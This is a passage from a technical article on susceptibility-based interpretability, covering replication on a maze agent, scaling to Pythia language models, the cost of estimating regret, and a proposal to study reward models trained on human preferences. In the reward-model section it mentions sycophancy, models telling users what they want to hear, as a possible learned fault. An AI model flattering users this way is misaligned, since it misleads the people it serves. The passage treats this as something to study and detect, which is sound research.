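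Another group could replicate the mouse results with few resources. It could train the agent with PPO, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in the maze version, and write its own sampler. If the stages remained but the groups of start states disappeared, the groups would depend on REINFORCE or on the original sampler. Running both samplers on both sets of agents would show which of the two was responsible.

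### What has scaled in language models

Researchers have already applied susceptibilities to much larger networks. Baker and colleagues used them on a language model with 3 million weights, and *Towards Spectroscopy* then extended the method to Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, and to 780,000 pieces of text.

An algorithm then linked each piece of text to others with similar susceptibilities, and searched for sets with many links inside and few to text outside. It found 510 clusters. One contains words that open a sentence, such as "Finally" and "Thus", and another contains the exponent 2 in formulas. The same sampling and clustering could replace a full list of an agent's start states, but it would be much harder to guess what the ForageWorld arenas in a cluster share than what the words in one share.

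Half of the clusters matched features found with sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for splitting a network's activations into interpretable parts. The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, so a cluster without a match might be an error or might reflect a real difference between the two models. The clusters also stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one small network. However, a test that starts from the small model's clusters cannot reveal anything that only the large model has learned. Murfet and colleagues' later work on the 1.4-billion-weight model is therefore more direct evidence that the method can be used at that size.

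These results concern next-word prediction, where loss takes much less computation to measure than regret does. The loss on a word is −log p(y | x, w), where p is the probability that the model with weights w gives to the actual next word y after the text x. The text already exists, so a transformer can process 1,000 words of it in parallel and return 1,000 exact losses. To estimate regret, the model has to write an answer one word at a time, and the result is a single reward that would differ if it wrote another answer. Elliott and colleagues say that most of the computing time for each sample in reinforcement learning goes to estimating the regret rather than updating the weights.

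Reusing old answers with importance weights would save time, but the estimate soon becomes unreliable as answers get longer. If a disturbance makes each of 1,000 words 1% more likely, the answer's weight is about 21,000. In practice some words become less likely and the changes partly cancel, but a few answers can still dominate the estimate.

Elliott and colleagues suggest substitutes for regret that take less computation, such as a learned value function, which predicts future reward without playing to the end. The value function would have to be accurate for the disturbed copies as well as the original model. If it were trained only on the original, it could miss the loss of skill that the sampler is supposed to measure. The mouse would be a good test case because its exact regret is available for comparison.

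### The proposal for preference training

Many developers train language models on human preferences in two steps. They first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it predicts which answer people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly on the reward model. Elliott and colleagues propose using susceptibilities in both steps but have tested neither use.

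In the reinforcement learning step, a prompt takes the place of a start state, and the answer that of the mouse's moves. A susceptibility would measure how one part of the language model responds when a certain prompt becomes more common, or when the reward for answers to that prompt changes. If the reward model always gives the same answer the same score, the environment adds no randomness after the prompt, so this setting could suit the theory better than ForageWorld does. But developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. The best policy then spreads its probability over many answers of different quality, and the theorem would need a new version.

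The reward model is an easier place to start, because it learns from fixed examples and needs no rollouts. Elliott and colleagues expect its training to favour simple rules, since preference datasets are small compared with the text that language models first learn from. They think this could explain why reward models rely on the length of an answer or its use of lists, and perhaps sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. *Patterning in Practice* already applies susceptibilities to reward models, but that does not establish whether a trade-off between accuracy and complexity causes these faults.

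Adapting the cheese experiment to reward models could help. Researchers could build a preference dataset where the better answer is the longer one except in a chosen share of pairs, which would play the role of α. With a share of 1%, a reward model that used only length would rank 99% of pairs correctly, just as a corner-seeking mouse does well when the cheese is rarely elsewhere. Researchers could then train a hundred small reward models for each share and check whether susceptibilities separate the exceptional pairs from the rest before the models learn to rank them correctly. The method would also have to beat the obvious alternative of giving the reward model long and short answers of equal quality and comparing the scores.

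Even then, the choice of data for the sampler would matter, as it did for the mouse. A reward model might show different groups depending on whether researchers sample with its training pairs or with pairs typical of its later use.

### What a toy can and cannot stand in for

The best reason to use the mouse is that it has been trained many times. With the cheese placed uniformly at random, about 79% of the networks had one or two distinguished directions. If Elliott and colleagues had trained only five networks, there would have been a 31% chance that all five had them, and the exceptions would have gone unnoticed. Taufeeque and colleagues had five networks in total, and the learning curves in ForageWorld also come from five runs per setting. Five runs is reasonable for agents of this size, but it can easily miss exceptions.

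Claims about small agents also take little compute to test. Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can reproduce and prove false. One such claim was that phase 2 leaves a lasting subroutine behind, and comparing runs that visited that phase with runs that skipped it gave evidence against the claim. The same comparison would take far more compute with a large language model, assuming that anyone could find a stage that some runs skip.

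Elliott and colleagues chose the environment and its settings because they show clear stages, so results from the mouse can't be used to estimate how often stages occur elsewhere. A method that works on three well-separated behaviours might still fail on a hundred overlapping ones.

A method that fails on a toy agent may still work on a harder case. Patterning, for example, gave no clear results on the mouse but worked in small language models. A larger network has more parts to measure, and its training text contains many more distinct patterns, which may help some methods.

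Sokoban would be a sensible next step for susceptibilities. Its moves are deterministic, the networks are small enough to train several times, and researchers already partly know what the path channels inside the network do. If the method works, it should show that levels needing long plans depend more on the weights that extend paths in those channels than easy levels do. Researchers could make that prediction before running the sampler, then check it by weakening the same weights and seeing which levels the agent no longer solves.
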